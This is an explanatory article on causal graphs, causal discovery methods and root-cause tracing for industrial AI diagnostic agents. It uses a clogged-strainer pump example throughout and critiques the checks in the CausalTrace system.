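# Explainable agent reasoning and root-cause tracing in industrial AI: can the people who rely on causal chains inspect them?

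## What a causal explanation is, and who in a plant needs one

Root-cause analysis (RCA) is the work of tracing a symptom, such as an alarm or a run of bad parts, back to the fault that started it. Engineers in factories, refineries and power stations have long done this by hand, using maintenance records. Industrial AI agents now do part of it. These are systems, usually built on a language model, that choose their own steps and tools to diagnose or manage plant equipment. Given an alarm, an agent might retrieve the sensor history, search old work orders and write up a diagnosis, typically as a chain of causes leading to the alarm. A frontline user (an operator, a maintenance technician or a line engineer) must then decide whether to act on it. If the chain is wrong, that person may stop a healthy machine or leave a failing one running, so it matters whether they can check the chain and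 what checking it would involve.

### A pump, a strainer and an alarm

Suppose a pump's main bearing, which holds the turning shaft in place, needs a steady flow of coolant. The coolant passes through a strainer, a mesh basket that catches debris. Over some weeks the strainer clogs and the coolant flow drops. The bearing heats up, the shaft runs less smoothly, vibration rises, and an alarm sounds. The day is also warm, and the air in the pump hall adds a little heat to the bearing, but on a cool day the alarm would still have sounded, perhaps somewhat later.

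A pattern-matching system could correctly report that the readings resemble past bearing failures. That is useful, but a technician who replaces the bearing based on that report alone will fit the new one into the same starved coolant circuit. *From Corrective to Predictive Maintenance*, a review of maintenance in the power industry, describes a similar case. Corrective maintenance replaces a seized bearing, while root-cause analysis also looks for the poor lubrication or oil leak that made it seize.

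A causal answer would be that the strainer clogged, the flow fell, the bearing overheated and the vibration followed. The technician can then ask questions that a resemblance cannot settle, such as whether the vibration will drop if they clean the strainer and leave the bearing alone, or whether a new bearing would last. Even thousands of old records may not help much here. If technicians on past jobs usually cleaned the strainer and changed the bearing in the same visit, the data show that doing both works, but not which one fixed the problem.

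### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes them as seeing, doing and imagining.

Association concerns what you can infer from one observation about another, such as how likely high vibration is when a bearing is hot. Past data are enough to answer this, since it only requires a record of which readings occur together. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) describes the model at this level as a joint probability distribution, a table of how likely every combination of readings is. The table can show that observing either a hot bearing or high vibration makes the other more likely, but not which one causes the other.

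Intervention means setting a variable by action, as opposed to observing its value. An example is the question "If I clean the strainer now, will vibration fall?" P(y | x) is the probability of y when you see x, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when you make x happen. Seeing a cool pump bearing is decent evidence that the strainer is clear. But if a technician cools the bearing with a portable cooler, vibration drops while the strainer stays clogged. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the general rule that an intervention overrides a variable's natural causes, so in the diagram you delete every arrow pointing into that variable and leave the arrows pointing out of it.

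A counterfactual is about the same incident with one thing changed. For example, the alarm sounded on this pump on this warm day. Would it have sounded if someone had cleaned the strainer last Friday? *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) points out that interventional questions usually look forward and counterfactual ones look back. RCA belongs on the counterfactual level more than people tend to notice. Someone who calls the clogged strainer the root cause is claiming that a clean one would have prevented the alarm, which nobody can test by rerunning last week.

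According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each higher level needs strictly stronger assumptions or data, and a counterfactual needs a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the mechanisms. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* notes that standard machine-learning models can generally handle only the observational questions. That limit holds for a model fitted to sensor readings alone, but it may not apply to an agent built on a language model. The language model's training text includes engineering writing that describes causes and effects, so the agent can make a correct causal claim that the plant's own data could never support. It can also make a claim that is true of pumps in general but wrong for the pump being diagnosed.

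Counterfactuals need a fully specified model, usually a structural causal model. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes are plant variables or events and whose arrows mean "directly affects". It then adds a rule for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and a noise term, which covers whatever the graph leaves out. For the pump, coolant flow depends on how clogged the strainer is and on noise, such as a half-closed valve. Bearing temperature depends on the coolant flow, the hall air and its own noise, and vibration depends on bearing temperature and its own noise.

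To work out an intervention, you replace one rule with a value you have chosen. For a counterfactual, you first use the actual readings to infer what the noise must have been that day. You then keep that noise fixed, change the one thing you are asking about, and run the rules again. Keeping the noise makes the answer specific to this incident rather than general to pumps of this type.

The usual definition also assumes that the noise terms are independent, which can easily be false in a plant. For example, a dip in the electricity supply that slows both the coolant pump and the hall's ventilation fans would disturb two variables at once. A model that omits the power supply would represent the two disturbances as independent.

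### What "the agent's causal chain" can refer to

People use the phrase for three separate things, and an agent can get one of them right and another wrong.

The propagation path is the route by which the fault actually spread, from strainer to flow to bearing temperature to vibration. It would be the same if no agent existed. The reported chain is the sequence of causes that the agent presents to the user. The process that produced the answer is whatever happened in the model and its tools between the alarm and the diagnosis. An agent may also write out its steps, but that account of the process may be inaccurate.

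Suppose the agent finds a work order from last spring in which a technician wrote "strainer clogged again", and bases its diagnosis on that without opening the flow readings. Its write-up still describes falling flow and then rising temperature. The reported chain matches the propagation path, but the agent used almost none of it to reach the diagnosis. The technician cleans the strainer and the pump recovers. Next month the coolant pump itself fails with similar symptoms, and the agent relies on the same work order and confidently reports the same chain, which is now wrong.

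An agent can also report its own reasoning accurately and still give a false causal chain. For example, it might find that the hall temperature and the bearing temperature rose together, conclude that the hot hall caused the overheating, and report exactly those steps, even though the hall was not the cause.

The agent may also name the strainer correctly but put the middle of the chain in the wrong order, with low flow causing vibration and vibration heating the bearing. Cleaning the strainer still fixes the problem, so nobody is likely to catch the mistake. It does harm later if an engineer reads the report and fits a vibration damper to keep the bearing cool.

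Opening the strainer housing settles whether the strainer is clogged. It gives no information about how the agent arrived at the strainer.

### How people do it by hand

The simplest manual method is the five whys. Why did the alarm sound? Vibration was high. Why? The bearing was hot. Why? It was short of coolant. Why? The strainer had clogged. Why? Nobody had cleaned it since the winter. The number five is a rule of thumb. Hospitals adopted root-cause analysis (RCA) from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and much of the frank writing about its tools comes from healthcare. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends the method for a "very superficial review" and rules it out as a key technique for incidents that arise from a complex system.

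A fishbone diagram (also called an Ishikawa diagram) covers many possible causes but doesn't trace each one in depth. The event is the head of the fish, and each bone is a factor that may have contributed. For the pump, the bones might be equipment, maintenance and surroundings, and the warm hall air would appear as prominently as the strainer. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review from veterinary medicine, explains that the order and position of the factors have nothing to do with their priority. The diagram gives a team a good list of possible causes, but the team still has to work out which ones contributed to the event.

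A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and branches downward to its possible causes, joined by "and" or "or". For example, a bearing overheats if it loses coolant or if its lubrication fails, and it loses coolant if the strainer clogs or if someone shuts a valve. Engineers normally draw these trees while designing a system, to estimate risk, but Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, points out that they can be invaluable after an accident too. The tree then serves as a list of possible causes, though it will omit any failure nobody thought of at design time.

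Why-because analysis is the most exacting of the four. Ladkin, an accident analyst at Bielefeld University, describes the procedure. The analyst collects the facts, picks the event to explain, and looks for its immediate causes. Each candidate has to pass a counterfactual test. A is a necessary cause of B only if B would not have occurred without A, with the world otherwise as close as possible to how it was. The analyst then looks for the causes of those causes in the same way and draws the result as a graph.

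The clogged strainer passes the test and the warm air fails it, because the alarm would have sounded on a cool day as well. (This depends on how one words the event. If the thing to explain is the alarm sounding at ten past two, and not later in the afternoon, the warm air may well pass.)

A second test checks for missing causes. If B had not happened, at least one of its listed causes must also have been absent. For example, a list that gives low coolant flow as the only cause of the overheating fails the test, because the bearing could have stayed cool despite low flow if a backup cooling line had cut in. The analyst therefore has to add "no backup cooling" to the graph. Where facts are missing, the analyst may add an assumption if it is labeled as one.

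Ladkin reports that graphs for in-house quality control typically have 10 to 25 nodes, and graphs for commercial aviation accidents 30 to 120. A beginner with supporting software can produce a passable first analysis in under two hours. That is quick for an investigation but too slow for an operator responding to an alarm.

### Is there ever one root cause?

Many safety researchers think the idea of a root cause is a mistake. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists eight problems with the method in hospitals. The first is its name, which implies that there is one cause, or a few, to find. Investigators then write a simple linear story instead of a messier, more useful one. Because they work under deadlines and among colleagues, they may also stop at "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out whatever their organisation would find hard to fix.

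In one example, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a cataract operation. The investigation blamed the presence of two lenses in the operating room and a failed double check. The hospital's plan included a new protocol, training and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted a wrong lens in another patient.

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also reports that analyses commonly stop at human error, and calls the search for a single cause "root cause seduction". Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that finding the cause of an accident is a psychological and social process that can never be wholly free of bias.

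In the pump example, a maintenance crew will tend to stop at the strainer, since they can clean it. Someone else could trace the problem back to the postponed cleaning round, and from there to the unfilled vacancy on the crew. A third person might cite the lack of an alarm for low coolant flow, since one would have caught the problem weeks earlier. All of these explanations are true, and each calls for a different fix.

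Leveson (2026), a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that the traditional picture of a process-industry accident as a chain of failures is incomplete. Conditions such as a bad valve design underlie the visible events, and systemic factors such as production pressure or poor maintenance procedures underlie those conditions. At the Texas City refinery, an explosion followed the overfilling of a tower. The causes, few of them random breakdowns, included an undersized blowdown drum, alarms and level sensors left broken by deferred maintenance, inadequate procedures, and trailers parked too near a hazardous unit.

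Leveson also describes losses in which every component works as its designers intended but the combination is unsafe. This is a problem for any automated tracer that looks for the variable that departed from normal, because such an accident may not have one. The tracer will then either find nothing or wrongly identify a variable as the cause.

Ladkin replies by defining a root cause as a necessary cause with no earlier cause behind it, given a stopping rule, which is an explicit and reasoned way of deciding where to stop. On this view, calling the strainer the root cause means that it is as far back as we agreed to go, for reasons we have stated. A workable rule for plant faults is to stop at the furthest upstream variable whose own behaviour departed from normal and whose correction would have prevented the symptom. The strainer meets both conditions. The hall air was unusually warm, but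 correcting it would not have prevented the alarm, and the missing flow alarm is not a variable that departed from normal.

Other rules are just as defensible for other purposes. In *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Wood and Allford (2025) often find three layers useful: a pipe broke, the maintenance programme had a defect, and the programme was out of date. Their root cause begins roughly where the pump rule stops.

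The reply seems right but incomplete. It shows users where the analysis stopped, so they can disagree with that choice, but it does not make the choice objective. Very little constrains the choice, which Ladkin lists as a limitation of why-because analysis. Being able to dispute the stopping point is probably enough for a pump alarm on an ordinary shift, but it is not enough for an explosion, where Leveson's objection still holds.

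### Who has to act, and how soon

If the right stopping point depends on the purpose, it also depends on the reader. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the nature of the work, and they will vary a lot between machines.

| User | What they must decide | Time they have | A question they need answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keep running, reduce load, switch to a standby pump or stop | Minutes | If I reduce the load, will the bearing cool? |
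| Maintenance technician | What to open first, and which parts to bring | Hours | If I clean the strainer, can the bearing stay? |
| Reliability engineer | Whether to change the cleaning interval or add a flow alarm | Days to weeks | Would monthly cleaning have prevented this? |
| Manager | Where to put money and staff, and whether other pumps are at risk | Weeks to months | Why did the cleaning slip, and where else has it slipped? |

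Operators and technicians mostly need to know what an intervention would do, and a short causal chain is enough for that. Engineers need a counterfactual, and managers need a chain that extends well beyond what sensors record.

Wood and Allford describe a similar progression from operational staff through managers to senior leaders, using a welding fire as their example. The first lesson is to purge the residue before welding. The second is to train people to purge properly. The last is that management had assumed purging was too simple to need much training. An agent that gives all of these readers the same causal chain has in effect chosen one stopping rule for them all.

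Other people get involved too. In TechTarget's *Agentic industrial AI and the indispensable connected worker*, Sundeep Ravande, chief executive of the software vendor Innovapptive, gives the example of a chemical plant with 1,000 frontline workers. An anomaly there creates work for operators, maintenance staff, the stores and warehouse workers who supply parts, and the safety officers who make sure the repair is safe.

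Checking is also harder because the operator's job has changed. Operators used to control the process directly. According to Leveson, they now mostly supervise the automation that controls it, and many of their errors come from confusion about the system's state. Leveson expects AI in process control to make this worse, though that is a forecast based on long experience, not a finding.

Industrial agents in 2026 mostly advise and coordinate rather than control equipment. The trade publication TechTarget describes them as helping to work out what needs attention, which technician to send, which part the job requires and when a person should review a recommendation, while conventional controllers still run the machinery. This is a journalist's reading of the market, not a count of installations, but vendors' announcements mostly fit it.

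The line between advice and action is moving, though. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes a collaboration, announced on October 21, 2026, on agents that "recommend or initiate corrective actions". The first planned uses are control-system monitoring, cybersecurity and energy optimisation, with plant staff keeping the critical decisions. Initiating an action goes beyond advice, and it is not obvious which corrective actions count as critical decisions. Ravande, who has a commercial interest in selling software, predicts fully autonomous plants in five to ten years.

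Until then, the quality of the advice depends heavily on records that the same frontline staff keep. TechTarget's *Connected workers are industrial AI's proving ground* describes an agent that recommends a repair from a sensor reading when somebody has already replaced the part, and a technician who records finished work on paper or in a text message instead of in the official system. At the pump, a record of work that was never done would be more harmful. If a technician closed Monday's work order without cleaning the strainer, an agent that relies on the record will rule the strainer out and build an orderly causal chain from some other cause. Unlike the technician who skipped the job, the operator on the night shift could not correct the error.

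## How a plant's causes and effects are drawn as a graph

An agent that traces the pump alarm back to the strainer needs a causal graph with an arrow from the strainer to the coolant flow. Either an engineer draws that arrow from knowledge of the plant, or an algorithm infers it from the sensor history. A technician can check an engineer's arrow by walking along the pipe to see whether it goes where the drawing shows, but few people on a shift could repeat the statistical test behind an inferred one.

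### Graphs from engineering documents

The most useful document is usually the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and sensors and how they connect. Coolant passes through the strainer before it reaches the bearing, so a clogged strainer can deprive the bearing of coolant, but a hot bearing can't clog the strainer. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), a guide to working with process data, recommends these diagrams as a source of causal information. It also recommends reading the control logic, because a signal's name can mislead. What looks like a raw temperature may be a value that software has already filtered or clipped.

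A pipe shows only that one thing could affect another, not that it does or by how much. Some causes act without a pipe, such as the warm air in the pump hall or a dip in the electricity supply.

Software often can't read engineering diagrams because most of them still exist as PDFs or paper drawings, according to Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) in *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*. Their system converts machine-readable diagrams into a knowledge graph, a database of items and the labelled relations between them, which a language model can query. The best combination they highlight reached 91% accuracy at $0.004 per task. That is good for looking things up, but about one answer in eleven is still wrong, and reading a diagram correctly is only the first step towards a causal graph.

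Engineers use cause-and-effect tables to specify alarms and automatic shutdowns, and mostly write them by hand. Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz (2026), in *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models*, generate one for a small mixing and bottling plant. Their knowledge graph holds the equipment, its operating modes and templates for common faults, such as a stuck valve or a clogged pipe. A database query starts from each safety action, finds the fault that action is meant to counter, and collects the associated equipment, symptom, cause and operating mode. The query produced 15 rows covering eight faults.

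A language model is first used at this point, to turn each row into a short description for operators and a formal rule that software can check. The prompt forbids the model to invent thresholds, equipment or sensor names, and Vyas and colleagues found no made-up equipment or failure modes in the descriptions.

This seems a sensible use of a language model, since it only has to reword the causes it is given. But the checks mostly compare the output with the knowledge graph rather than the plant. If an engineer left a cause out of a template, it will also be missing from the table, the description and the rule, so all three will still agree. The query also starts from safety actions, so a fault with no action attached won't appear in the table.

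*Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) uses a language model to turn the documentation of an emergency cooling system from a decommissioned nuclear reactor into a graph of what must work for the system to do its job. The graph links the overall goal to functions and then to components through "and" or "or" connections. In five runs, the language model reproduced the upper levels of the reference model perfectly. At the lower levels, it missed one to three components per run and got between 89% and 96% of the "and" and "or" connections to components right.

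An error in those connections can make a diagnosis wrong. If two pumps are joined by "or", either one is enough to provide cooling. If the model wrongly joins them by "and", the diagnostic software will treat the loss of one pump as the loss of cooling, because it follows the model mechanically. Marandi and colleagues estimate, from limited experience, that their method cuts months of expert work to days. They leave the final review to experts, particularly at the detailed levels. Experts would also have to catch errors in the documents themselves, such as a drawing that omits a bypass line fitted last year.

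### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery is the attempt to infer a causal graph from recorded data. One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after two of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a graph that connects every variable to every other, then removes each connection for which there is another explanation in the data.

*Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) explains the algorithm with a four-variable example that also fits the pump. Suppose the plant records coolant flow, hall air temperature, bearing temperature and vibration, and that flow and hall air temperature both affect bearing temperature, which affects vibration. The algorithm starts by drawing a line without an arrowhead between every pair of variables, six lines in all.

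1. It removes the line between any two variables that are independent, meaning that knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Coolant flow and hall air are independent, so their line goes.
2. It removes the line between two variables that become independent once you hold a third fixed. Low flow goes with high vibration, but only because of the bearing. Among records with the same bearing temperature, flow tells you nothing more about vibration. The line from flow to vibration goes, and so does the line from hall air to vibration. The algorithm then tries holding two variables fixed, then three, until there is nothing left to test.
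3. It looks for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour, here flow and hall air with bearing temperature between them. It did not need to hold bearing temperature fixed to make these two independent, which is only possible if both arrows point into bearing temperature. Had bearing temperature caused them both, or passed an effect from one to the other, they would have been associated.
4. It orients the remaining lines so that they create no further pattern of that kind and no cycles. An arrow from vibration to bearing temperature would create one, so the arrow must run from bearing temperature to vibration.

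With the hall air sensor, the algorithm recovers the true graph. Without it, flow, bearing temperature and vibration are linked in a row, and step 3 cannot orient either link. Three graphs then fit the data equally well: flow heats the bearing, which causes vibration; vibration heats the bearing, which changes the flow; or the bearing temperature drives both of the others. More data of the same kind would not show which is correct. Whether to cool the bearing or damp the shaft depends on the direction of the arrow between bearing temperature and vibration, which the algorithm can find only with the hall air sensor.

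Colombo and Maathuis (2012) explain in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* that the PC algorithm is guaranteed to find the set of graphs that fit the data equally well, leaving a line without an arrowhead wherever those graphs disagree about direction. The guarantee requires that the independence tests are all correct, the true graph has no cycles, and no unrecorded variable causes two recorded ones. The data must also be "faithful" to the graph, which roughly means that no causal effects cancel out so exactly that they leave no statistical trace.

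With real data, some tests will be wrong. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that a single wrong test can affect the whole graph. The result can also depend on the order in which the variables are listed. Colombo and Maathuis ran the algorithm on measurements of 5,361 yeast genes, shuffling the order 25 times. Each run kept roughly 5,000 lines, but only about 1,500 appeared in every run. Their modified versions of the algorithm can remove this dependence, and a plant with a few hundred sensors and years of records should be less affected even without them.

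Unlike PC, greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no connections. It repeatedly adds the connection that most improves a score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. When no addition helps, it removes connections for as long as that improves the score. Given enough data, it reaches the same set of graphs as PC under nearly the same assumptions, so it would not identify a single graph for the three-variable pump either.

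LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can determine which of two variables causes the other if its assumptions hold. It treats each variable as a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and it requires that the noise not follow a bell curve. Suppose Y equals X plus noise, and X and the noise each take any value between −1 and 1 with equal probability. If you predict Y from X, the error is just the noise, which has the same spread whatever X is. If you predict X from Y, the error varies a lot when Y is near 0 but almost disappears when Y is near 2, because Y can only be near 2 when X and the noise are both near 1. When the error depends on the predictor in this way, the assumed causal direction is backwards.

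This difference vanishes when the noise is bell-shaped, and Glymour and colleagues note that the direction gets harder to find as the noise gets closer to a bell curve. The basic version of LiNGAM also assumes no cycles and no hidden common causes. Because it gives every connection an arrowhead, its graph looks more certain than one from PC, even when its assumptions are wrong.

### Why plant data mislead these methods

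A control loop can hide the relationship that an algorithm is meant to detect. Suppose the pump has a controller that opens a valve to send more coolant whenever the bearing warms up. As the strainer clogs, the valve opens further and the bearing stays at the same temperature. In the records, the bearing looks unaffected by the fault until the valve is fully open.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple feedback loop in which a controller adjusts its output to hold one variable at a fixed target despite an outside disturbance. The output and the disturbance both directly affect the controlled variable, yet their correlations with it were 0.002 and 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero. The disturbance and the output had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable. An algorithm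 that treats zero correlation as "no direct link" would delete the two true arrows and keep a false one between the disturbance and the output. More data would not help, because the controller suppresses those two correlations by holding the variable at its target.

A control loop can also make an effect look like its opposite. Siang and colleagues repeat an example about a distillation column, where returning more condensed liquid (the reflux) makes the product purer. The controller and the operators raise the reflux whenever purity drops, so high reflux coincides with low purity in the records. Someone who ignored the chemistry would conclude that reflux makes the product less pure. Siang and colleagues advise checking whether each loop was on automatic or manual when the plant recorded the data.

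*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, November 2026) uses 1,190 simulated batch plants to test eight methods for finding the direct causes of one target, such as product quality. Putting one of those causes under a controller barely affected the three methods that adjust best for other variables. This result need not contradict Kennaway, whose simplest loop has a constant setpoint. In the simulated plants, the recipe changes the controller's setpoint during every batch, so the controlled variable still moves and its effects still show. A refinery that holds steady conditions for weeks is probably closer to Kennaway's case.

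The methods Ziletti tested did much worse on plants that combined several difficulties: a weak signal, strong hidden common causes, strong links among upstream variables, measurements taken downstream of the target, and causes that only act jointly. Out of ten such plants, PC ranked an effect of the target as its most likely cause on eight, and a time-series version of LiNGAM did so on nine. Over all 230 plants with these difficulties, the best method ranked a true cause first 48% of the time, against 13% for guessing. Some methods often returned no cause, which is less likely than a wrong answer to send a technician to the wrong machine.

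When Ziletti made the hidden common causes stronger and changed nothing else, two of the methods still ranked a true cause first on all ten plants. However, each hidden cause in the benchmark affects the target only through a variable that the plant records, so a method can remove the false association by adjusting for that variable. If a hidden cause acts directly on both the target and another variable, adjusting for recorded variables can't remove the false association between them.

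An extension of PC called fast causal inference (FCI) allows for hidden common causes. It can sometimes show that two variables must share one, and it marks the other connections as undecided. Newer work also allows for hidden causes in fault diagnosis. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) uses graphs of the kind FCI produces, and *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) searches for structural causal models that could explain a fault with any number of hidden causes.

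PC, GES and LiNGAM all assume a graph without cycles, so feedback violates their assumptions even when no controller is involved. The usual remedy is to add time to the graph, so that pressure now affects the valve a moment later, which affects the pressure after that. But plant databases normally store averages over fixed intervals, so a loop that acts within one interval looks instantaneous. Unsynchronized clocks in different vendors' equipment can also make events appear in the wrong order.

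Recorded faults are scarce too, and few have a known cause. For *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery*, Mehling, Pieper and colleagues (2026) collected 170 recordings of normal production from a computer-controlled lathe. To get faults with known causes, they had to simulate the machine, connect the simulation to a real controller and inject 100 faults. Normal recordings contain little evidence about how faults spread. If a strainer never clogged during recording, no algorithm can learn from those records what happens when it does.

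Experts also drew a causal graph of the lathe, with 92 variables and alarms and 104 arrows, so Mehling and colleagues could compare learned graphs with it. They used the F1 score, which is 1 when an algorithm finds every arrow and adds no false ones. The PC algorithm scored between 0.29 and 0.40 on subsystems of 11 to 17 variables and 0.15 on the whole machine. Mehling and colleagues did not tune the algorithms, which probably lowered their accuracy somewhat.

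A poor graph can make diagnosis worse than having no graph. Further results from the same team, reprinted in *PRIM* (2026), show how well a simple method ranked the causes of faults in the three subsystems. They are measured by MAP@3, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when true causes are near the top of the first three suggestions. The method averaged 0.78 with the experts' graph and 0.57 with one learned by PC. A version that used no causal graph and looked only at what had changed most recently scored 0.60.

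### CausalTrace, an agent that learns its own graph

*CausalTrace* (Shyalika, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that handles every step from sensor data to an explanation in plain language. The paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of AAAI, a leading AI conference. CausalTrace is part of SmartPilot, a factory assistant whose other agents predict anomalies, forecast output and answer workers' questions.

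The test used a university production line where robots assemble and take apart a model rocket. The data cover 30 hours and 285 complete cycles. In some cycles a part is missing, such as the nose, and the agent has to find out why. A feature-selection algorithm picked eight variables, which experts approved, and two causal discovery methods each produced a graph of them. The graph from LiNGAM has 20 arrows, and the one from DiffAN, which uses a diffusion model to work out the causal order of the variables, has 15.

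Eight variables form 28 pairs, and LiNGAM connected most of them. At least five of its arrows are missing from DiffAN's graph. Shyalika and colleagues do not report how closely the two graphs agree or how either compares with a graph drawn by experts, and the arrow counts alone give little reason to trust one graph over the other.

The next step is to work out how strongly each variable affects every other, including through intermediate variables. LiNGAM's model is X = BX + ε, where X is the list of variables, B is a table of direct effects and ε is noise. Solving for X gives the table of total effects:

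T = (I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

I is the identity matrix, which represents each variable's effect on itself. B holds the direct effects, B² the effects that pass through one intermediate variable, and so on. Suppose a drop of one litre per minute in the pump's coolant flow heats the bearing by 2 degrees, and each degree adds 0.1 units of vibration. The drop then adds 0.2 units of vibration in total, even though no arrow runs directly from flow to vibration. A false arrow makes every total effect calculated through it wrong.

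CausalTrace puts this table into the prompt of a language model, which uses it to answer operators' questions. Users can also see the graph and add or remove variables and arrows. The software checks these edits against an ontology, a formal description of the process and its parts. This check can catch edits that make no sense for the equipment, but it can miss arrows that are plausible but false.

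On anomalies with known causes, Shyalika and colleagues report a MAP@3 of 94%, against 44% for a baseline that ranked variables by their correlation with the anomaly. The causal graph may not account for the whole gap, because CausalTrace also uses expert-set ranges for each sensor's readings at each stage of the cycle, and an out-of-range reading is itself a strong clue. The researchers tested a version without the ontology and knowledge graph, but they report only the quality of its text answers, not its MAP@3. A fairer comparison would give the correlation baseline the same expert ranges.

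### Two checks that a false arrow can pass

CausalTrace includes two checks on its arrows. One measures how stable each arrow's strength is across many random resamples of the data. The software learns a graph from each resample and records the strength of every arrow that appears. It then scores each arrow as 1/(1 + σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the arrow's recorded strengths, and keeps those that score at least 0.6.

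The score depends on the units. Suppose the effect of bearing temperature on shaft movement has a σ of 0.5 micrometres per degree. The score is then 1/1.5, or 0.67, which counts as "moderately stable". In millimetres, σ is 0.0005 and the score rises to 0.9995, which counts as very strong and stable. In nanometres, σ is 500 and the software discards the arrow. Putting all variables on a common scale first would solve this, but Shyalika and colleagues do not mention doing so.

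The text describes a score based on how often an arrow appears, but the printed formula leaves frequency out. An arrow that appears in just one resample has a σ of zero and gets a perfect score of 1. Even if the other resamples were counted as zeros, an arrow that appears in 5 resamples out of 100, with a strength of 0.3 each time, would still score about 0.94. The software may do something more sensible than the printed algorithm. But even a well-designed stability score would only protect against chance, because a hidden common cause that creates a false arrow will tend to create it again in every resample.

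The other check, called counterfactual validation, is meant to test whether an arrow is causal. A user picks an arrow from A to B, and the software multiplies a change in A by the learned total effect to predict the change in B. It then compares the average of B in records where A was low with its average where A was high. If the predicted and observed differences are close, the software treats the causal effect as well supported.

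But the software has only analyzed records in which A happened to be high or low, and nobody has changed A. This is association, the lowest of Pearl's three levels, and it can go wrong when a production line has a hidden common cause.

Suppose that line speed L affects both motor current C and vibration V, and that the plant doesn't record L:

C = L + noise
V = L + noise

L and the two noise terms are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Current (C) has no effect on vibration (V), but the two rise and fall together. Suppose a discovery algorithm therefore draws an arrow from C to V. It estimates the strength of the effect by dividing the covariance of C and V by the variance of C. The covariance is 1 because C and V share only L, and the variance of C is 2 because L and C's noise term each contribute 1. The estimated effect is therefore 0.5.

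For a change in current from −1 to 1, the predicted change in vibration is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. In the records, vibration averages −0.5 when current is near −1 and 0.5 when it is near 1, so the observed change is also 1.0. The arrow passes the check with no error, but vibration would not change if a technician changed the current and left the line speed alone.

An arrow from vibration to current would also pass the check, because the example is symmetrical. The check would therefore support two opposite causal claims, both false. It can detect some mistakes, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship, but not this one, because line speed affects both the prediction and the observation.

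We don't know whether anything like this happened with the rocket data. A test would reveal it. An engineer would hold the line speed constant, change the motor current some other way, and see whether the vibration changes. Process engineers already do something similar in a step test, where they change one input on purpose and record the response. Siang and colleagues advise planning such tests in detail with plant staff, to disturb production as little as possible. In a simulator, the test takes almost no effort. Ziletti replayed simulated batches with the same noise but one variable shifted, and the target changed only when the shifted variable was one of its direct or indirect causes.

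Recording line speed would also expose the error, without disturbing the production line. Among records with the same speed, current and vibration are unrelated, so PC would remove the link between them, and a regression that included speed would estimate the effect of current on vibration as zero. But somebody first has to suspect that speed matters. An operator who has heard the production line get louder as it speeds up might well suggest it, and could add line speed to the graph in CausalTrace's editor. The software would still need speed readings to test the idea.

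## How a fault is traced back to its cause

Suppose the pump's causal graph is correct. The strainer affects the coolant flow, the flow and the hall air affect the bearing temperature, and the bearing temperature affects vibration. Finding the cause of the alarm still takes some work, because a clogged strainer disturbs everything downstream of it. By the time the alarm sounds, four of the five readings are well away from normal.

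The methods are easier to compare with numbers. Let each variable stand for its deviation from normal, so that zero means an ordinary day. S is how clogged the strainer is, A the hall air temperature, F the coolant flow, T the bearing temperature and V the vibration. The structural causal model is:

F = −0.8S + N_F
T = −0.9F + 0.5A + N_T
V = 0.7T + N_V

The N terms are noise. S and A have no causes in the graph, so their whole deviation counts as their own noise. The alarm sounds when V goes above 2. On the day of the alarm, the plant records S = 5, A = 1, F = −4.2, T = 4.5 and V = 3.0.

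### Walking upstream

The simplest method starts at the alarm and follows the arrows backward from one abnormal variable to the next until it reaches one with no abnormal causes. If "abnormal" means more than 2 away from normal, the trace goes from vibration to bearing temperature to flow to strainer, and stops there. It does not follow the branch to the hall air, which is only 1 above normal.

A technician can repeat this walk with a drawing and a screen of sensor trends, which is a major advantage. Its weakness is the threshold. If someone sets it at 4.3, the flow reading of −4.2 counts as normal, the walk stops at the bearing temperature, and the technician orders a new bearing.

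*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, "smooth traversal", that needs no threshold. It gives each variable an anomaly score and picks the variable whose score rises most above that of its most anomalous cause. If we use the size of the deviation as the score, the strainer's score rises by 5 from zero, the hall air's by 1, and the bearing temperature's by 0.3 above the flow's. The scores for flow and vibration don't rise above those of their causes. The method therefore picks the strainer.

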